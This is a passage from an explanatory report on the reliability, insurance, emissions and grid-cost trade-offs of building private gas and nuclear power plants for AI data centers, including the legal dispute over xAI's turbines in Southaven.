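The calculation is wrong if the turbines share something that can fail, because one event can then stop them all. Suppose they all get their gas from one pipeline that is out of service for 48 hours a year. With 14 turbines, the site would be short of power for about 52 hours a year instead of 4, and even with 100 turbines it would be short for 48. The pipeline outages are also much worse than the earlier shortfalls, because they leave the site with no power at all.

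Turbines of the same model may also share a design defect, hot weather reduces every turbine's output, and a cyberattack on the control system could stop the whole plant. Bracewell warns that many property policies exclude cyber events, and that cyber policies may not adequately cover physical damage to equipment.

### How the cover works and where it stops

During construction, the main policy is builder's risk, which pays for damage to the unfinished project. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *The AI Data Center Boom* (2025), it may also pay for lost income and extra costs, such as design fees, when the project is late. Insurers call this delay in start-up cover, and it normally applies only if insured damage caused the delay. For example, it could cover a delay caused by a turbine being dropped and damaged, but not one caused by the factory delivering the turbine a year late.

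Construction policies also tend to exclude the most valuable equipment on the site. Clyde & Co's *Data Centres at the Core* (2026) says they often don't cover the computer hardware, so a data center looks to an insurer much like an office or warehouse project. The main difference, it says, is how much power a data center needs, and especially its need for on-site backup or generation.

Once the data center is open, property insurance pays for damage to buildings and equipment. Business interruption cover pays for income lost during repairs, usually after a waiting period and up to a maximum time and amount. It also normally requires physical damage to insured property. Wood (2026), in *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy*, reports that three financial regulators have responded differently to the problem of outages, and that none of their responses settles who pays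 when a data center has one.

Insurers sell non-damage business interruption cover, and they can extend an ordinary policy to damage at a supplier's property. Both usually have much lower limits than the main policy. The table shows how typical policies would treat several kinds of loss, though a policy's wording can change the result.

| Event | Cover that might pay | Usual limit or exclusion |
|---|---|---|
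| A crane drops a turbine during construction | Builder's risk and delay in start-up | Waiting period |
| The pipeline or turbine is a year late | Usually none | No insured damage |
| A turbine fails suddenly | Equipment breakdown and business interruption | Excludes gradual wear |
| An explosion closes the gas supplier's pipeline | Extension for damage at suppliers | Low limit; may apply only to named suppliers |
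| Gas runs short in a freeze | Non-damage business interruption | The owner must buy it separately |
| A tenant demands compensation for an outage | Service guarantee cover | Ordinary business interruption cover excludes penalties |
| A fire destroys the plant and a data hall | Property and business interruption | Total limit for the site |

The late gas pipeline for OpenAI and Oracle's New Mexico campus is an example of an uninsured delay. Ordinary delay cover would be unlikely to pay because nothing has been damaged.

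Owning the plant can also improve a data center's insurance cover, though brokers mention this less often. A data center has damage of its own to claim for when its turbine breaks, but usually not when the grid fails. One that buys power from a contractor's plant is closer to a grid customer, because the damaged turbine belongs to someone else. It needs either a policy extension for damage at suppliers or a contract that makes the contractor pay.

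### Service guarantees to tenants

Many data center owners rent space to AI companies and guarantee a minimum level of service. If the power fails too often, the tenant gets money back and may be able to leave. *As Data Center Demand Accelerates, Utilities Face a New Risk Landscape*, by the insurance broker McGriff, says that traditional business interruption policies don't cover fines and penalties. It also says that the cover a power supplier needs depends on who owns the plant and whether the customer pays for energy or capacity. A supplier that has to buy replacement power when its plant fails can lose far more than the cost of the repair.

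Suppose the owner guarantees full power 99.99% of the time, which allows 53 minutes of shortage a year. In the ten-turbine example, the owner would need 15 turbines to meet that guarantee without grid backup, and one long pipeline failure would still break it. Claims Journal's *Lack of Proper Insurance Coverage for Data Centers Presents Pitfalls* (2025) reports that Lockton has launched insurance for service agreements, so owners can now buy some protection. They can also offer weaker guarantees to tenants that will accept more downtime, as Meta does at many of its own sites.

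### How much insurers will cover at one site

S&P Global's *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* puts the insurable value of the largest campuses at $20 billion to $30 billion each. In July 2026 the broker Willis estimated that insurers worldwide could together offer up to $15 billion for a large data center (InsuranceERM, *Data centre insurance capacity hits $15bn but fresh cedant approach needed*, 2026). The owner of a $30 billion campus could therefore insure at most half of it. *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) likewise reports that up to half the value of a very large campus may be uninsured.

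Adding a $5 billion private power plant to a $25 billion campus raises the value in one place by a fifth, but it doesn't raise the amount that insurers are willing to risk there. Having a contractor own the plant helps only partly, because many of the same insurers may have a share in both companies' policies.

Lenders often want insurance for the full cost of construction, according to Swiss Re research reported in *Demand and risks for global data centre insurance growing, Swiss Re says* (Kaesebier, 2026). But a campus is rarely at risk of losing everything at once. Willis thinks many firms may be buying cover "beyond their actual exposure". If engineers can show that the worst plausible fire would destroy one data hall and half the power plant, a limit well below the campus's full value may be enough.

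### Insurance for reactors

Ordinary property and liability policies in the United States exclude damage from nuclear reactions, radiation and radioactive contamination, whatever the cause. A data center's property policy therefore wouldn't cover contamination from an accident at a neighboring reactor, even if the data center's owner had no part in running the reactor. The exclusions protect insurers from the thousands of simultaneous claims that a bad accident could produce.

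Reactor owners get cover from specialist groups instead. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool in which many insurers each take a small share of every risk, sells liability cover for harm to other people. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by power companies, covers damage to the reactors. It also covers the owners' losses when accidental damage causes an outage, typically once the outage has lasted 12 weeks.

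The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs liability for nuclear accidents. The owner of a large reactor must buy $500 million of liability insurance for its site. If claims exceed that, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute, up to roughly $160 million for each reactor. The insurance and these contributions together provide about $16 billion. The owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide further compensation. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to 2065.

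The full system applies only to reactors that generate at least 100 MW of electricity. Many SMRs are smaller, including X-energy's (80 MW), Oklo's (75 MW) and Kairos's (50 MW). Owners of these smaller reactors need much less private liability insurance, and the federal government covers up to $500 million beyond that. TerraPower's 345 MW reactor is large enough for the full system.

The Act would help a data center only after a nuclear accident, and would pay nothing if the reactor shut down for repairs. It covers harm to other people and their property, but not property at the reactor site that is used in connection with the reactor. The owner of a data center built beside a reactor to use its power could end up in court over whether this exclusion applies to its servers.

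Property insurance could be a heavy cost for small reactors. In Insurance Business' *Power companies confront rising demand amid fragile grids*, Kate Fowler of Willis says that US reactor owners must buy $1.06 billion of property insurance whatever the reactor's size. The 50 MW Hermes 2 would need the same coverage as a 1,100 MW reactor, which is 22 times as much per megawatt. The premium should be lower for a smaller, less valuable plant, but probably not 22 times lower.

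AXA XL's *Data center power; is nuclear the answer?* reports a widespread belief that the nuclear insurance pools will cover SMRs once they are running. The insurer adds that nobody fully understands the risks of small reactors built for particular sites. AI companies have time to work out how to insure the reactors, since no SMR will be running at a data center for years and most of the planned ones would feed the grid.

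### How much the risk matters

Engineers have solutions to most of these problems, but each has limits. Batteries smooth out power swings and keep the site running while a spare turbine starts. A four-hour battery covers only a twelfth of a 48-hour gas outage. Spare turbines work well when breakdowns are independent, but they don't help if the gas pipeline fails.

Dual-fuel turbines can switch to diesel if the gas supply is interrupted. At the efficiency Rabobank assumes for gas engines, a plant producing 1 GW would burn about 1.5 million gallons of diesel a day, or roughly 165 tanker loads. Storing two days' supply is feasible, but it creates the pollution risk Howden describes on its environmental page. A second pipeline helps if it draws on different gas fields.

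A grid connection helps most. If the grid is available 99.93% of the time and fails independently of the private plant, the site with twelve turbines would lack enough power for about seven minutes a year instead of 171 hours. The true figure would be higher, because a severe freeze can cut the gas supply to the data center and the grid's power stations at the same time. Many onsite gas plants are only bridge power until a grid connection is ready, as BloombergNEF notes, so the worst exposure at those sites should last a few years.

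An early start is also worth much more than outages are likely to cost. A 1 GW data center earning $250 million a month would lose about $340,000 for each hour without power. The 19 full-power hours lost each year with twelve turbines would cost $6.6 million, and a 48-hour gas outage would cost $16 million. Opening one month earlier would earn as much as 15 such gas outages would cost. These figures exclude damaged chips, penalties and tenants who leave, but even losses several times larger wouldn't cancel out the gain from opening a year or two early.

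Two of the insurers' points hold up in this comparison. A late power plant can wipe out the time the developer hoped to gain, and ordinary insurance won't pay for most such delays. A fire or explosion that destroyed much of a campus could cost billions. If half of that loss were uninsured, a large technology company could probably absorb it, but a smaller developer might not recover.

Brokers and insurers, including Howden, earn more if data centers buy more cover. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Offer a Potential $10 Billion Windfall for Insurers* (2026) reports S&P's estimate that premiums could reach $10 billion in 2026, twice the size of the world aviation insurance market. Swiss Re expects premiums of $24.2 billion by 2030. This financial interest doesn't make their warnings wrong, and Willis's remark about excessive cover is more credible because it goes against a broker's interest.

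### What loss data exist

The published figures mostly describe data centers in general. Allianz Commercial (2026) says that losses from major fires and natural catastrophes can already reach hundreds of millions of dollars. Lockton describes frequent small faults that cause expensive interruptions. Uptime Institute's latest annual outage analysis, as reported by the trade magazine Datacentre Solutions (2026), found that outages have been declining, though making data centers more resilient is getting harder.

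These records come largely from sites with a grid connection and backup generators, so they are of little use for judging a campus that runs day and night on hundreds of gas engines. S&P Global says the shortage of historical loss data is a problem for insurers even with large data centers on the grid. Only about 2 GW of the onsite plants on Thomas's list were operating in mid-2026, and most had been running for less than two years. That is long enough for problems such as the wear Malik describes to appear, but too short to show how often a pipeline fails or a fire spreads from the turbines to the servers.

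## The case for connecting to the grid instead

The climate scientist Hausfather (2026) writes in *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions* that most data center developers would rather connect to the grid than build a power plant. An off-grid site has to buy its own spare generators, whereas customers on a grid share them. In the earlier example, a site that needed ten turbines had to install 14, or 40% more, to match the reliability of an average grid connection. Large grids usually need only 15% to 20% spare capacity, because hundreds of power stations rarely break down at the same time.

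Supporters of grid connections want to shorten the wait for them so that fewer developers have a reason to build private plants. BloombergNEF makes this case in its November report and calls a grid connection "the more sustainable option in developed markets". Bloomberg Philanthropies, which funds campaigns against fossil fuels, commissioned the report.

### How much private plants add to emissions

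BloombergNEF estimates that building and running every gas plant developers have announced alongside US data centers would raise emissions by an amount equal to 10% of the US power sector's 2025 total. The plants would emit the equivalent of 345 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, or about 23% of that total. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, this is 152 million tons more than the data centers would cause by drawing power from the grid. The 10% appears to be that difference.

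A separate estimate in August had a more alarming headline because it did not compare gas plants with grid power. In *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*, Day and Chediak (2026) assumed that 126 GW of planned plants would use single-cycle turbines and run at 60% of capacity. They estimated that the plants would emit 318 million tons a year, compared with 1,485 million for the whole US power industry in 2025.

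Both estimates assume developers build everything they have announced, which hardly anyone expects. BloombergNEF counted 165 GW of US plants, and the table scales its figures down from that total. The second row uses the 30% completion rate for past gas projects. The last row uses a November count by Cleanview, which found 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction.

| US plants running | Emissions a year | Extra compared with grid power | Extra as a share of the power sector's 2025 emissions |
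|---|---|---|---|
| All 165 GW announced | 345 million tons | 152 million tons | 10% |
| 30% of them, about 50 GW | 104 million tons | 46 million tons | 3% |
| Operating or under construction, about 21 GW | 43 million tons | 19 million tons | 1.3% |

Even the amount in the last row is large for one industry. EconoTimes' *Study Ties U.S. Data Centers to 25.7 Million Metric Tons of CO2* (2026) reports that 403 of the largest US data centers caused 25.7 million metric tons of CO2 emissions in the year to April 2025.

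Private plants pollute more than the grid mainly because the machines developers can get quickly waste more fuel. Hausfather estimates that gas engines emit about 740 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per megawatt-hour and single-cycle turbines about 705. Those figures are 63% to 80% higher than the average emissions for the Texas grid, the mid-Atlantic grid or the country as a whole. BloombergNEF's totals imply a gap of 79%. Hausfather's figures include methane, a strong greenhouse gas. He assumes 2.3% of it leaks before the gas reaches the plant and another 2.8% passes through engines unburned. The gap is 31% to 63% for carbon dioxide alone.

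However, average grid power is not quite the right comparison, because the emissions a data center adds depend on which power stations produce the extra electricity it needs. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) seems reassuring, since it projects that new clean generators will produce enough to meet all new demand through 2030. Haley and Walter seem to disagree in *U.S. Data Center Emissions Through 2040*. They expect data centers' emissions to rise by 50% to 110% in four years, because demand is growing faster than clean generation and existing fossil-fuel plants will have to run more.

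These findings conflict less than they appear to. Rhodium also found that higher data center demand would hardly change how much generating capacity the grid has in 2030. If the same clean generators will open with or without the data centers, gas and coal plants will meet most of the extra demand by running more.

Connecting to the grid still produces lower emissions than using on-site engines and turbines if efficient gas plants supply the extra power. Hausfather estimates that a combined-cycle plant emits only 7% to 10% more than the US grid average. The grid loses its advantage if old coal plants supply the extra power, since coal power emits roughly 1,000 kilograms per megawatt-hour. Engines and turbines were clearly worse than the local grid in six of the seven data center hotspots he examined. The exception was Cheyenne, Wyoming, where coal supplies nearly 60% of the power.

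### Why a temporary plant may keep running

BloombergNEF worries more about how long the plants will run than about their emissions in the first few years. Many developers describe their plants as bridge power, but a company that has already paid for a plant can save money by keeping it running.

If a company has already spent $5 billion on a plant for a 1 GW site when the grid connection arrives, it can't recover that money by closing the plant, so it only needs to compare the plant's running costs with the price of grid power. At Rabobank's prices, fuel costs $32 to $41 per megawatt-hour and grid power costs $90 to $95. Assuming maintenance adds $15, the company saves at least $34 on every megawatt-hour it generates itself, or about $300 million a year if the site draws 1 GW continuously. Grid power would be cheaper only if gas cost more than $8 per million Btu, roughly twice what Rabobank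 assumes.

A company short of computing power can also keep the gas plant and use the new grid connection to run more chips, in which case the connection doesn't replace any gas.

Grid power can cost a company less than running its own plant. Some utilities charge large customers for most of the capacity they reserve, whether they use it or not. If half of the $90 to $95 is fixed in this way, each megawatt-hour the company takes from the grid adds only about $45 to $48 to its bill, while generating one costs $47 to $56. The company would then do better to switch the plant off most of the time. It could also sell the turbines while other buyers are still waiting for them, or return them if they are rented. At xAI's first Memphis site, the generators became mainly backup once the site was connected to the grid.

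If an off-grid gas plant keeps running, its disadvantage is likely to grow. Gas plants on the grid can cut back whenever solar or wind power is cheap, so grid power gets cleaner as solar and wind capacity grows. An off-grid plant has to keep burning gas unless its owner builds solar panels and batteries on site. Newsroom America mentions a study by the think tank Energy Innovation that found renewables and storage could meet rising demand reliably and more cheaply. BloombergNEF found that developers have used very little renewable power on site, because it takes more land and they can't turn it up on demand.

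### The dispute over xAI's turbines

Burning gas also exposes people nearby to nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The best-documented dispute over this pollution involves xAI's turbines on the border between Tennessee and Mississippi.

The evidence on air quality is mixed. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found from satellite data that peak nitrogen dioxide levels close to the Memphis site had risen 79% since xAI arrived. The city of Memphis commissioned tests in June 2025 and reported no dangerous levels of the pollutants it checked, but environmental lawyers objected that the tests left out ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Both results could be correct, because a peak can rise sharply and still stay below a health limit.

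Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports allegations that the turbines at the newer site in Southaven emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. Estimates like these often assume that every turbine runs at full power all year, as regulators do when they decide whether a plant needs a permit. Actual emissions may be lower, and how much of the pollution people breathe depends on the wind and the height of the exhaust stacks.

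The NAACP, a civil rights organization, is suing xAI under the Clean Air Act, which lets private groups enforce pollution rules in court. It accuses the company of running dozens of turbines in Southaven without the required permits. In June 2026 the Trump administration tried to take over the case and end it. Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed* reports that the Justice Department argued the NAACP couldn't sue if the government objected. The judge refused the request in October, according to *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

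On October 30, Judge Debra Brown also refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her ruling that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan. She held that the NAACP has the right to sue under the Act, but she hasn't decided whether xAI broke the law. xAI has asked a federal appeals court to pause the case and told the court that the US military relies on xAI's chatbot, Grok, for targeting.

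The ruling on mobile sources matters for the argument about speed. xAI started quickly in Southaven partly because Mississippi let it run turbines on trailers for up to a year without an air permit. If courts decide that such turbines need a permit first, developers will lose some of the time they hoped to save. But the ruling interprets Mississippi's plan, and other states' plans may differ.

### Connections that the grid can interrupt

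Utilities build lines and substations for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so there is often spare capacity the rest of the time. With a flexible, or non-firm, connection, a data center can use that capacity before the utility finishes its upgrades. In return, it has to take less power when the grid is under strain.

In a Boston Consulting Group study, *Powering AI through grid-positive data centers*, Brijs, Geerinck and colleagues (2026) estimate that this can reduce a wait of five to ten years or more to between two and four years. They modeled data centers in northwest Europe whose supply the grid operator could cut by half. If the operator cuts supply 10% of the time, the computers fail to complete 3% to 4% of their work, and if it does so 30% of the time, they could fail to complete up to 8%. Every 1% of lost work reduces profit by 1.5% to 2%, because most of a data center's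 costs stay the same.

For a 1 GW site that earns $3 billion a year, the lowest margin in the earlier example, losing 8% of its work would cost $360 million to $480 million a year. Getting power two years sooner would earn the site $6 billion, so the worst-case cuts would take more than 12 years to cancel out the gain.

Operators can also recover some of the lost work by moving it to another hour or data center, which is called load shifting. *Data centres for grids*, an October 2026 report by the energy think tank Ember, estimates that only 3% of data center capacity can be shifted this way. A 1 GW site could shift about 30 MW, while the grid operator in the European example could take away 500 MW. Ember found that switching to on-site generators would relieve the grid more than load shifting, and that the two work best together. Data centers publish little about how they use power, so Ember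 relied on assumptions from earlier research.

Brijs and colleagues are more optimistic, and estimate load shifting can recover 20% to 60% of the lost work. A site that normally uses 70% of its capacity has to give up 20 percentage points when the operator halves its supply, so recovering that much work means shifting 4% to 12% of its capacity. The type of work probably explains some of the difference from Ember's 3%. A company can pause training an AI model for a few hours, but chatbot users expect an answer at once. AI companies could make more of their work flexible by charging less for slower service. Google already sells a slower version of Gemini for about half the standard price.

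Most data centers with flexible connections would therefore still need batteries or a gas plant. Brijs and colleagues say that grid operators in crowded areas can often offer only connections that they may interrupt a lot, which makes on-site generation hard to avoid. But a plant that runs for 10% of the year burns about a tenth as much gas as one that runs all the time, and a site that keeps half its grid supply needs a smaller plant. Combining a flexible connection with a backup plant is a good compromise for developers who can get such a connection, although they still have to wait for engines or turbines.

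It is less certain whether governments can speed up connections. BloombergNEF reviewed policies in 17 markets and found most too new to judge. The best evidence it cites is the drop in AEP Ohio's queue after applicants had to commit money. Removing speculative projects makes planning easier, but AEP Ohio still has to build the lines, and it doesn't expect to serve any of the remaining 13 GW reliably until late 2031.

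### Who pays for the grid

Supporters of self-supply reasonably counter that a data center spares households the cost of new lines and substations if it builds its own plant and stays off the grid. When a data center connects, the utility may need to build this equipment, and it recovers much of the cost from all its customers.

A November study in *Nature Energy* by Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University supports the first part of this argument. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026), they followed four large US grids from 2020 to 2025, using records of roughly 4,000 data centers, some only planned. Annual transmission investment on these grids rose from $2 billion to $34 billion. Feng and You linked $8.25 billion of infrastructure costs in 2025 to data center growth. Data centers paid $3.12 billion of this, and the other $5.13 billion fell largely on residents.

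Data centers also raise the wholesale price of power, which is what utilities pay generators. According to Arshad, the study's estimates of this increase for 2025 are nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and almost 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth. Wholesale power makes up 30% to 50% of a household bill, so if utilities passed on the whole increase, bills there would rise by roughly 5% to 10%. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* reports that poorer and rural households bear a disproportionate share of the rising costs.

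Other researchers have found much smaller effects, or none. EPRI's *Have data centers raised your electric bill* (2026) found that the cost of each unit of electricity falls as demand grows, because more customers share the fixed costs of the grid. It found no evidence that growth in business demand shifts costs onto households. *Don't blame the data centers* cites a University of Southern California study, which found that the part of the local wholesale price that reflects crowded lines rose by $2.30 per megawatt-hour in the year after the first data center opened at a point on the grid. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay $23 more per year if the utility passed on the full increase.

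EPRI works for the electricity industry, which benefits from higher demand, but its finding is plausible for a grid with spare capacity. Where power is scarce, new demand is more likely to raise prices. The paper behind EPRI's summary, *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill* (2026), cautions that future shortages could reverse the effect. Shortages have already raised costs in the region run by PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. PJM pays power stations to be available when demand is high, and Brijs and colleagues report that the price it pays rose about tenfold in two years. PJM's independent monitor attributes 63% of the 2025–26 increase to data centers.

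So households do sometimes pay for data centers' growth, but self-supply is an expensive way to prevent it. The $5.13 billion in grid costs that data centers left others to pay across four grids is about what Holbrook and colleagues estimate one off-grid plant would cost for a 1 GW site. A company that can afford such a plant could pay its full share of grid costs instead of buying turbines. Regulators would first have to change how utilities charge large customers, which could take years.

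Going off-grid also doesn't fully protect households from higher energy bills. About 60% of American households use gas for heating or cooking, and Matthias Fripp of Energy Innovation told MIT Technology Review that more demand for gas could raise the price they pay. That demand could also raise electricity prices, since gas plants produce much of the country's electricity. If a data center uses a private plant only until it can connect to the grid, it will still need the grid upgrades a few years later.

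An off-grid data center also pays nothing toward the fixed costs of the existing grid. Brijs and colleagues estimate that a 1 GW data center with a well-designed grid connection would save other customers $1 billion to $2 billion over 25 years by sharing those costs. The estimate is for northwest Europe, and the saving could be smaller in US regions that need many new lines.

Self-supply does have one clear advantage for households, which is that a private plant's owners and lenders bear the loss if the AI boom fades. On the grid, the remaining customers could have to pay for unneeded lines and power stations, a risk that Fortune (2026) described in July. Large deposits and minimum bills reduce this risk, unless the developer goes bankrupt.

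### New rules and votes

Arshad's example of a state that now expects data centers to bring their own power is Delaware, which acted in August 2026.

Laws of this kind can have different effects. Requiring a plant behind the meter adds to the emissions and lock-in that worry BloombergNEF. A state can instead let a data center connect to the grid if its owner pays for new generation there. BloombergNEF thinks this can speed up connections, but notes that US developers in many regions can meet such a requirement with gas. Ireland's rules also allow gas, but require data centers to match 80% of their yearly demand with additional renewable energy.

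Other decisions stop data centers altogether. Day and Chediak reported in August that the governor of Texas had announced a pause in approvals. More than a third of the private gas projects in their analysis were in Texas, many because the state had been so welcoming. In November, local voters voted against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. These votes took place where the issue had reached the ballot, so they probably exaggerate the opposition nationwide. A University of Pennsylvania survey last summer found that 61% of adults, and 70% of those under 30, opposed new data centers in their area.

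Developers can't count on self-supply to win these voters over. It answers some complaints about electricity bills but puts a power station next to the data center, with the noise and exhaust that people in Southaven object to. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reported in July that local opposition was getting in the way of large off-grid projects. Brijs and colleagues expect less resistance to data centers that help the grid, though voters who reject any data center nearby may not care how it gets its power.
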